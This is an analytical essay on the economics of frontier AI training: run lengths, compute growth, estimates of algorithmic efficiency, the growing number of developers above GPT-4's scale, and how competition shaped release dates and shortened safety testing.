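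### Old runs become quick, but new ones still take months

The length of a run follows from the same quantities:

time = compute ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

For GPT-4, this gives

2.1 × 10^25 ÷ (25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.33) ≈ 8.2 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 95 days. Now suppose that OpenAI repeated the run on 100,000 of Nvidia's later H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation:

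2.1 × 10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40) ≈ 5.3 × 10^5 seconds.

That is about six days, because the cluster has four times as many chips, each is about three times as fast, and utilisation is slightly better. The cluster is roughly the size of xAI's Colossus when it opened in August 2024, less than a year and a half after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI similarly calculated that GPT-3, which took two weeks to train in 2020, would take under two hours on Colossus. It also found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, a 95-day run would take 38 days a year later, 15 days after two years and 6 after three.

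A frontier training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would still occupy the same 100,000 H100s for 146 days. In a year, the cluster could in principle complete 59 runs the size of GPT-4's but only two or three the size of Grok 4's. This helps explain why models above a fixed compute threshold multiplied while models close to the largest did not clearly become more common.

The length of the run itself, however, explains little of the wait between generations. Nearly three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and 95 days is less than a tenth of that. Most of the wait seems to have been the time it took for a run of GPT-4's size to become practical. If the largest feasible run grows by a factor g each year, an increase by a factor k takes

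ln(k) ÷ ln(g) years.

GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. When compute grows four to five times a year, an increase that size takes between 2.6 and 3.1 years, and the actual gap was 2.8 years. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had historically raised compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model, which would take roughly three years at the same growth rates. A threefold increase takes eight or nine months. Developers can therefore use the same growth in compute for a few widely spaced large upgrades or for more frequent small ones.

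### The longest useful run

A developer short of chips could instead train for longer. But if it wants the best possible model by a certain date, an early start has a price: it commits the developer to older chips and older methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the balance lies. Suppose that the amount of useful training a dollar buys per day grows at a continuous rate g per year. For a fixed budget and a fixed deadline, a run of L years then achieves a total proportional to

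L × e^(−gL).

Starting a training run of length L slightly earlier adds time in proportion to 1/L but lowers the quality of the chips and methods in proportion to g, the rate at which they improve. The run's total effective compute is therefore largest when the two effects are equal, at L = 1/g.

If only chips improve, at the 2022 paper's rate of 0.28, the best length for a training run is 3.6 years. It is much shorter if methods improve too. In a newer calculation, Epoch AI assumed that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. That gives g = ln(3) + ln(1.35) ≈ 1.4 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The confidence interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because methods could be improving anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year.

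In the original analysis, growing budgets were another reason to wait, and they reduced the best length for a training run to 6.5 months. Epoch AI left them out of the newer calculation, reasoning that a developer can add newly bought chips partway through a run. It still counted hardware progress, because money spent on chips today can't buy better ones next year.

One objection is that developers don't work to fixed deadlines. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues reply that many developers start at different times, and the one whose training run is closest to the best length will have the largest model in any given quarter. This sets a limit for the most impressive models only if the largest run produces the best model, which was often untrue in 2025. The argument also fits developers that own their chips better than those that rent them, because a renter can wait until shortly before the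 deadline and then use many more chips for a short time. Hardware failures and unpredictable progress are further reasons to keep runs short.

Nine months is therefore more of an upper limit than a target, and a developer loses relatively little by training for much less time. With g at 1.4, a 100-day run achieves about 71% as much useful training as an 8.6-month run that costs the same and ends on the same day. The shorter run also lets the developer settle the model's design more than five months later, when it knows more about what works and what its rivals have released.

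Epoch AI found that training time for large language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach the limit in about May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies runs of about 100 days in mid-2024, close to the reported length of GPT-4's. Once runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only through more and faster chips. At the rates since 2018, that would slow growth in compute from 3.6-fold to 2.4-fold a year, unless developers expanded their clusters faster.

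Competition may stop training runs from getting longer before then. GPT-5 is the best-documented case, though the account is Epoch AI's inference, not OpenAI's own. By 2025, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI could have put much more post-training into a model as large as GPT-4.5, or started a bigger pretraining run that would have taken several months. Either would have required too much time or too many experiments, so OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August. If this is right, the release date limited the size of the training run.

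### The largest runs after 2024

In the published record, the largest training runs grew rapidly until early 2025 and barely grew after that. The largest known run grew about 22-fold in the 23 months from GPT-4 to Grok-3, or fivefold a year. Grok 4, which was barely larger, still held the record in September 2026, so growth from GPT-4 to that date averaged only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's 2026 summary still gives about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, but an average over so many years can hide a recent slowdown.

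Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Growth of fivefold a year would have brought them to more than fifty times. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded the threefold level but did not clearly outperform the best models from other developers. Epoch AI expected the pause in growth to be temporary. Post-training had been such a small part of the total that developers could multiply it without adding much compute overall, but once it took up much of the budget, further growth would again require much larger runs.

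Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that the pause lasted longer than that. This threshold is only about five times GPT-4's compute, and 100,000 H100s could reach it in 29 days. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers only "most" of the models, so the largest could still be above 10^26.

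A shortage of chips in one place is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024 to June 2026, growing about ninefold. A developer using the entire record site could have finished a 10^26 FLOP run in less than a week.

### Compute for experiments

Much of the capacity went to research. Before a final run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, became available when both went public in January 2026.

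| Developer | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The exact shares are uncertain. For MiniMax, one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost, and that model could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The shares also measure spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the total FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently due to failed jobs and waiting between runs.

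For release timing, though, spending is the more useful measure, because it roughly tracks how long the chips are in use. The 9.6% that OpenAI spent on all its final runs is equivalent to about 35 days a year of its whole research capacity. Halving the length of every final run would therefore free less than 5% of that capacity for other work. Finding out faster which ideas work could free much more.

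Developers behind the frontier should be able to skip many experiments, since they can learn from the leaders which methods work. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether the idea is right.

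## How better algorithms let more developers reach the same level

One aim of those experiments is to find methods that get the same performance from less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, a term that covers network design, the training procedure and often the choice of training data. Better methods let a developer with a record-sized cluster build a more capable model. They also make it cheaper for other developers to match last year's best model, so several companies can soon release models at a level that only one could reach before.

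### Effective compute

The usual measure converts better methods into the extra compute that would have had the same effect:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to the methods of a reference year, which are given a value of 1. Suppose a model from 2022 took 10^23 FLOP to train, and an equally good one would have taken 4 × 10^23 FLOP with 2020 methods. Relative to 2020, efficiency is then 4 and the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year.

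It is hard to know what the old methods would have needed to match recent models, because nobody trained a model of GPT-4's size with the methods of 2014. Researchers therefore either compare old and new models at a level the old ones could reach, or fit a formula and extrapolate.

### Estimates from images, text and benchmarks

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known image recognition networks and recorded the least compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, a low level of performance. By 2019, that compute had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months, or falling about 1.7-fold a year. Newer networks needed fewer passes through the training images and, in most cases, less arithmetic per image. The result depends somewhat on the starting point, and the factor would have been 30 if AlexNet's team had stopped training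 after 62 passes. Progress was faster in translation, where a Transformer from 2017 matched a system from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a reduction of about fourfold a year.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted the next token in standard collections of text. A model's average error on this task is its loss, and the formula splits the loss into two parts:

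loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

The first part shrinks as the model gets more parameters, N, and the second as it trains on more tokens, D. To represent better methods, the team let N and D count for more each year, as if newer models had more parameters and data than they really did. They then estimated how quickly this effect grew.

In their results, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew roughly threefold a year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to yearly gains of 64-fold down to 1.5-fold, and the team doubts the fastest rates. The range is wide partly because developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The central estimate implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though the team did not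 directly observe a gain that large in the data. Physical compute grew roughly a millionfold over the same period.

Ho, Denain and colleagues used the capability scale behind the ECI instead of text prediction. They assumed that a model's capability θ depends on its training compute C as follows:

θ = k ln C + q

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and q is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama generations, since Meta had trained all the sizes in a generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at any time, q rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth a factor of

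e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

in compute. Efficiency therefore grew about sixfold a year, but the plausible range is from no gain at all to 50-fold. The choice of Llama generation alone moves the central estimate from fourfold to 20-fold.

A higher figure than the earlier threefold is unsurprising because benchmark scores reflect post-training and better-chosen data, while a model's loss on a fixed text mostly reflects pretraining. The two estimates are compatible, since both ranges are wide.

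### Where the gains came from

The largest single gain in language modelling came when Transformers replaced recurrent networks. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that, for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, this switch improved performance as much as using 9.6 times the compute (90% confidence interval 4.3 to 34.5). That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The true value could be higher, because the Transformer also made it practical to use far more compute.

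The next large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so on a fixed budget, doubling the parameters halves the tokens. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models, and GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter. The mistake probably lasted two years partly because the two rules give similar recommendations for small models, and the large training runs needed to expose it were expensive.

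Mixture-of-experts models need less computation because they use only part of the network for each token. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use an estimate from earlier research that puts the gain at about twofold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from 2026, raises this to perhaps threefold for the more refined version in DeepSeek-V3. The essay also points out that much engineering work is hardly reflected in FLOP counts. Large training runs would not be possible without engineers who keep ever larger clusters busy and make long documents fit in memory.

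Better data may have contributed more than better networks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of training recipes and data sets, using one published recipe and one public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about a 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

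That is slower than the other estimates for language models, partly because the baseline was already a Transformer. The training runs were also tiny, using at most 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. They think newer recipes mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from failing, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

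A project called nanochat trained a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The sceptical essay's rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Without the hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, again about 1.9-fold a year.

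### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one change at a time. They trained small Transformers, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, and including the move from recurrent networks, they would have given a 21.7-fold gain, but the team measured only 7.9-fold.

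They then compared Transformers with recurrent networks at several sizes. The recurrent network needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending those curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the recurrent networks. The Transformer accounts for 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The other changes on the list, including mixture-of-experts, add a combined factor of only about 2.6.

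If this is right, much of the measured progress came from buying more chips. Suppose the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 100 at 10^24. If a developer adopts it in 2018 and over the next few years only scales its training runs from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP, its efficiency relative to the old network rises tenfold with no further change to its algorithms. The sceptical essay uses this argument against the eight-month halving time. It estimates that learning methods since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla, have brought less than a tenfold gain in total.

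The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, though. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many. The result for Chinchilla also assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice until 2022, which is unknown for many models.

The effect matters much less over a single year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. A fairer test would apply the new methods to a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain at constant scale would be 2.5-fold, which is somewhat lower but still large.

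A company that can afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP or more therefore gets most of the benefit that better methods can offer. A university group with a few graphics cards gains much less. This fits the fact that nearly all the developers that had released large-scale models by 2024 were companies.

### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3

GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21.4 months later, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore

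6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

less than a sixth of GPT-4's. If the two models were merely equal in ability, the compute needed for that ability fell by a yearly factor of

(2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 3.3 × 10^24)^(12/21.4) ≈ 2.8.

DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, with 88.5% on MMLU against GPT-4's 86.4%, so the true gain was larger. If DeepSeek-V3 was as capable as GPT-4o, it was 0.17 above GPT-4 on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues used. With k at 0.168, that difference would correspond to another factor of about 2.75 in compute, making the yearly gain fivefold.

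The main uncertainty is GPT-4's compute. If the estimate is off by a factor of three in either direction, the compute needed to reach the same ability could have fallen anywhere from 1.5-fold to 5.2-fold per year. One pair of models is also too little evidence for a general rate, since DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient.

Better algorithms also shorten training runs. On the cluster OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, at the same utilisation, a run of DeepSeek-V3's size would take 15 days instead of 95. A company with about 4,000 of the same chips, less than a sixth of that cluster, could finish it in roughly three months. Cheaper hardware reduces the cost further. If algorithmic efficiency triples and computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold each year, matching a model that cost $40 million to train would cost about $10 million after one year and $2.4 million after two.

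### How fast followers catch up

Followers may catch up faster than these rates suggest, because they know that a level is achievable, can read about some of the methods, and can train on the output of stronger models. An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 measured this catch-up directly. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less compute than any before them, to estimate how quickly the compute needed fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

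One critic objected that the result depended on inefficient models. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 had used a lot of compute for their level of ability, so almost any later model from Meta or xAI would look efficient by comparison. When the analyst repeated the calculation without these models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew that part of the objection.

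The critic's other complaint is harder to answer, because the method is clearly unstable. The estimated yearly decline in the training compute needed ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, depending on the score chosen, and some trend lines rest on only two or three models. Later developers may also have trained more specifically for the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The analyst's best guess for the following year was a 20-fold decline, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. The evidence for catch-up faster than threefold a year is fairly good, but the 60-fold figure deserves little weight.

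The next table converts these rates into the time it takes until a tenth of the original compute is enough to match a model.

| Basis | Efficiency gain per year | Months until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 times | 44 |
| GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, if equal | 2.8 times | 27 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 times | 25 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | 15 |
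| Catch-up analysis, median | 16 times | 10 |
| Catch-up analysis, weighted average | 60 times | 7 |

These times assume that the follower's compute stays constant. In practice it grows too, and better algorithms then shorten the lag even if the leader also uses them. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both grow 4.5-fold a year. With compute growth alone, the follower reaches the leader's current level after ln(10) ÷ ln(4.5) years, or about 18 months. If algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold a year for both, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and the lag shrinks to about 11 months. With a shorter lag, more developers release a model that matches the leader's before that level is out of date.

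Release dates can understate how far other developers trail the leaders, because leaders don't release every model right away. Anthropic's charts from December 2026 include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model at the time.

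### Anthropic's account of recent progress

Kaplan wrote in the article accompanying those charts that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish put most of the year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that he credits a large part of the recent gains to more efficient training.

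Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, but outside evidence supports the general claim. The best score on the ECI rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Over much of the same period, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, so larger training runs can't explain much of the acceleration. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

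Anthropic's data show how much models can improve after pretraining. Kaplan published the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2023, in reply to similar figures from OpenAI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its next two versions had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. On the same index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Studies that measure progress by loss alone, including the one behind the threefold estimate, miss these gains.

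Pretraining has also improved quickly since then, at least at OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from figures for 13 models that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than from 2022 until then. More compute could explain some of that. Our World in Data's highest compute estimate for any model is now about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, which is nearly twice the figure for Grok 4. Algorithms may therefore have mattered more at Anthropic in 2026 than at OpenAI.

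If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models, they have also underestimated algorithmic progress. In the formula θ = k ln C + q, a compute figure three times too high makes a model's methods look three times less efficient than they are. Estimates inferred from benchmark scores are especially prone to this error because they are based on the assumption that a developer needed as much compute as others did for the same score. A developer with better methods therefore appears to have used more compute than it did. About half of Epoch AI's notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

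### Research on algorithms needs compute too

Better algorithms and more compute are not fully separate causes, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A developer with the same staff as a rival but a tenth of the research compute would progress about 35% as fast (10^−0.45). The exponents for staff and compute are one analyst's guess, but few people dispute that both matter. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

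The experiments behind many published ideas used little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. Together, the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in a modern training run. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic. Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, could still have developed about half of the 36.

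Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that an idea still helps in a large model. That later work can take most of the compute when a method's benefit grows with scale. The compute used in the papers that introduced the innovations has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. At that rate, the typical innovation would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train.

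Followers avoid much of this cost when the leaders publish. Barnett found 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five and taken 12 from elsewhere. When a leader keeps a method secret, followers have to rediscover it with their own researchers and chips.

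## More developers, more money and competition over release dates

Using published methods to build a leading model requires expensive chips. By 2024 almost no university could afford them, but the number of companies that could had grown quickly. These new developers added to the number of releases, and competition may also have affected when each company released its models.

### From universities to companies

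According to the 2023 AI Index, universities released most significant machine-learning models until 2014, but in 2022 industry released 32 and academia three. In Stanford HAI's count for 2025, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models, or 92%. Five came from partnerships between companies and universities, two from other organisations, and one from academia alone.

Industry's share of notable models has grown, but the latest figures probably exaggerate the growth. The 2025 edition put that share at 60% for 2023 and nearly 90% for 2024. Epoch AI tends to add university models late, so first counts overstate industry's share. Universities also still take part in joint projects. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four of the notable models of 2025, and the University of Illinois to three.

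### Developers near GPT-4's scale

A compute threshold makes it easier to count the companies at the frontier. The table shows each developer's first model on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's training compute.

| Developer | Country | First model above 10^25 FLOP | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
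| Inflection AI | United States | Inflection-2 | Nov 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | GLM-4 | Jan 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron-4 340B | Jun 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
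| Meta | United States | Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| xAI | United States | Grok-2 | Aug 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | Metabrain | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

Three developers had passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2023, and eleven had by the end of 2024. Several estimates are so close to the threshold that a small error would remove a company from the count, but the increase doesn't depend on them. If the threshold is raised to GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the count still rises from two to eight.

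Listing developers by the ability of their models, rather than by training compute, would give a somewhat different list. DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing from the table because they built strong models with less than 10^25 FLOP, while Aramco, an oil company, is included but is not a serious rival to OpenAI. By October 2024, models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had equalled GPT-4o or narrowly beaten it on some benchmarks, according to an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, summarised in *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI still led on reasoning, with o1.

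### What made entry possible

Private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024, according to the AI Index's 2025 edition, up 18.7% from 2023 and over 8.5 times the 2022 total. Those figures imply roughly $4 billion in 2022 and $29 billion in 2023, so most of the increase came in the year after ChatGPT's release. Much of the money went to a few companies. Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, Amazon committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic that September, and xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion in December.

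A new company didn't need to own a data centre, because it could rent chips from a cloud provider. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large starts from the known cost of the training run and the prices of one such provider, Scaleway. At the H100's peak speed and 40% utilisation, the run would have needed

1.1 × 10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40) ≈ 2.8 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or 7.7 million chip-hours. About 3,600 chips could do that in 90 days. At $2.50 per chip-hour, an assumed but realistic price, the bill is about $19 million. Final runs took up 10–23% of research compute spending at the three companies for which figures exist, so the experiments around such a run might bring the total to between $85 million and $200 million. Mistral raised about €385 million in a single round in December 2023.

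The founders of the new companies often came from the older ones. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Mistral's three founders had worked at DeepMind and Meta, and one had co-written the Chinchilla paper. They founded the company in April 2023 and released Mistral Large ten months later, whereas OpenAI took more than seven years from its founding to release GPT-4. Staff also moved back to the large companies. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's team, which effectively removed Inflection as a competitor. According to Lazzaro (2024), in *The furious pace of AI model releases underscores AI's rapid progress*, Google made a $2.7 billion deal largely to rehire Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer.

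Published methods saved newcomers some research, and open-weight models let them build a product on someone else's model while preparing their own. Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the best closed models, trailing them by about four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. But newcomers can seldom copy the training code, which developers withheld for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made open source for only four.

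### What became more concentrated and what did not

The top three organisations accounted for about 43% of notable models from 2014 to 2024 (Google, Meta and Microsoft) and 44% in 2025 (OpenAI with 19 models, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11). These shares show little sign of the trend Stanford HAI describes, in which frontier systems are increasingly concentrated among a few organisations. The comparison is rough, since a pooled figure for eleven years hides changes from year to year.

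The ranking of the top companies changed more. Google produced about a quarter of all notable models up to 2024 but only an eighth of those released in 2025. Almost a third of the notable models OpenAI has released since 2014 came out in 2025, as did more than half of Anthropic's. Meta, which had the second-most notable models over the whole period, with 86, released three in 2025.

The United States and China still dominate, with 50 and 30 of the notable models of 2025. South Korea followed with five, and France and the United Kingdom had one each. The first count for 2024 gave China only 15, but according to the 2026 edition, the number fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's late additions must therefore have more than doubled China's 2024 figure, so comparing the first counts would greatly exaggerate China's growth.

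Compute gives the best support for Stanford HAI's view. Epoch AI's list included twelve developers by mid-2025, after the Chinese company Huawei joined it. Only five, all American, had a model with an estimated compute of at least a tenth of Grok-3's: xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, whose model was still in training. Reaching GPT-4's level had become much easier, but the leading developers had moved beyond it. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

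### Launch dates and the pace of development

Companies with close rivals have a reason to launch early. But launching a finished model sooner is not the same as developing models faster, and the two affect release cadence differently:

release date = date the model is finished + waiting time

gap between releases = gap between finishing dates + change in waiting time.

Cutting the wait between finishing a model and releasing it brings later releases forward, but only faster development can keep the gaps between them short. Suppose a company finishes a model every 12 months and holds each one for six months before releasing it. If it cuts the wait to one month, the next release comes after seven months instead of 12. The one after that comes 12 months later again, because the wait is no longer changing.

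Anthropic had a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly because it feared speeding up a race between companies. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, after ChatGPT had made the race public, and explained that Claude was by then no longer as far ahead of publicly available AI. The lack of a public rival seems to have delayed the release by more than six months.

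GPT-4 came out on the same day. OpenAI had been preparing it for a safer launch for about seven months, since early August 2022. Without that wait, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have been about 27 months instead of 34, still longer than any earlier gap between GPT generations. OpenAI used the time for more post-training, and the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content.

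OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, partly because it was worried about a race between developers. It also asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching the model would affect competitors. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would slow the race, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months.

### Launches timed against rivals

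Some announcements were clearly timed to compete with a rival's. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before a Microsoft event about its own AI search engine, but did not open Bard to the public until 21 March. OpenAI showed its video generator Sora on 15 February 2024, the same day Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, but did not release Sora to customers until December. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference. The text version was available at once, but the new voice feature, which had attracted the most attention, did not reach most subscribers until September.

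In these cases, rivalry mostly moved the announcement. A history based on announcement dates would therefore exaggerate its effect on what people could use.

GPT-5.2 is a better example of competition changing an actual release date. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's best model on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days later and 28 days after GPT-5.1. Fortune (2025) described it as the first element of a counterattack and quoted Sam Altman as saying that "you just don't let any competitor get oxygen". Three weeks is too short to develop such a model from scratch, so OpenAI must have had most of it already. The next general version, GPT-5.4, came 84 days later. A short gap followed by a long one is consistent with OpenAI having brought GPT-5.2 forward, although one case can't rule out chance.

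Shared launch dates allow a rough test, using the six OpenAI and eight Anthropic flagships that 新智元 counted in 2026 up to 22 September. If the companies had picked dates at random from the 189 weekdays in that period, the expected number of matches would be

6 × 8 ÷ 189 ≈ 0.25.

At least two pairs of rival models came out on the same day: GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The chance of two or more such matches by coincidence is about 3%, or 7% if companies launch only from Tuesday to Thursday. This is suggestive at best, because people notice the matches first and test them afterwards.

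Rivals have ways to learn of each other's plans. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the financial start-up Farsight, told CNBC that companies can watch how much cloud capacity is available, because they all rent from the same few providers, and that rumours spread quickly through the industry. IT之家 included his remarks in its report on the first week of September 2026, in which Ahmed Abbasi also says that the number of updates that week was no coincidence.

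### Shorter safety testing

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

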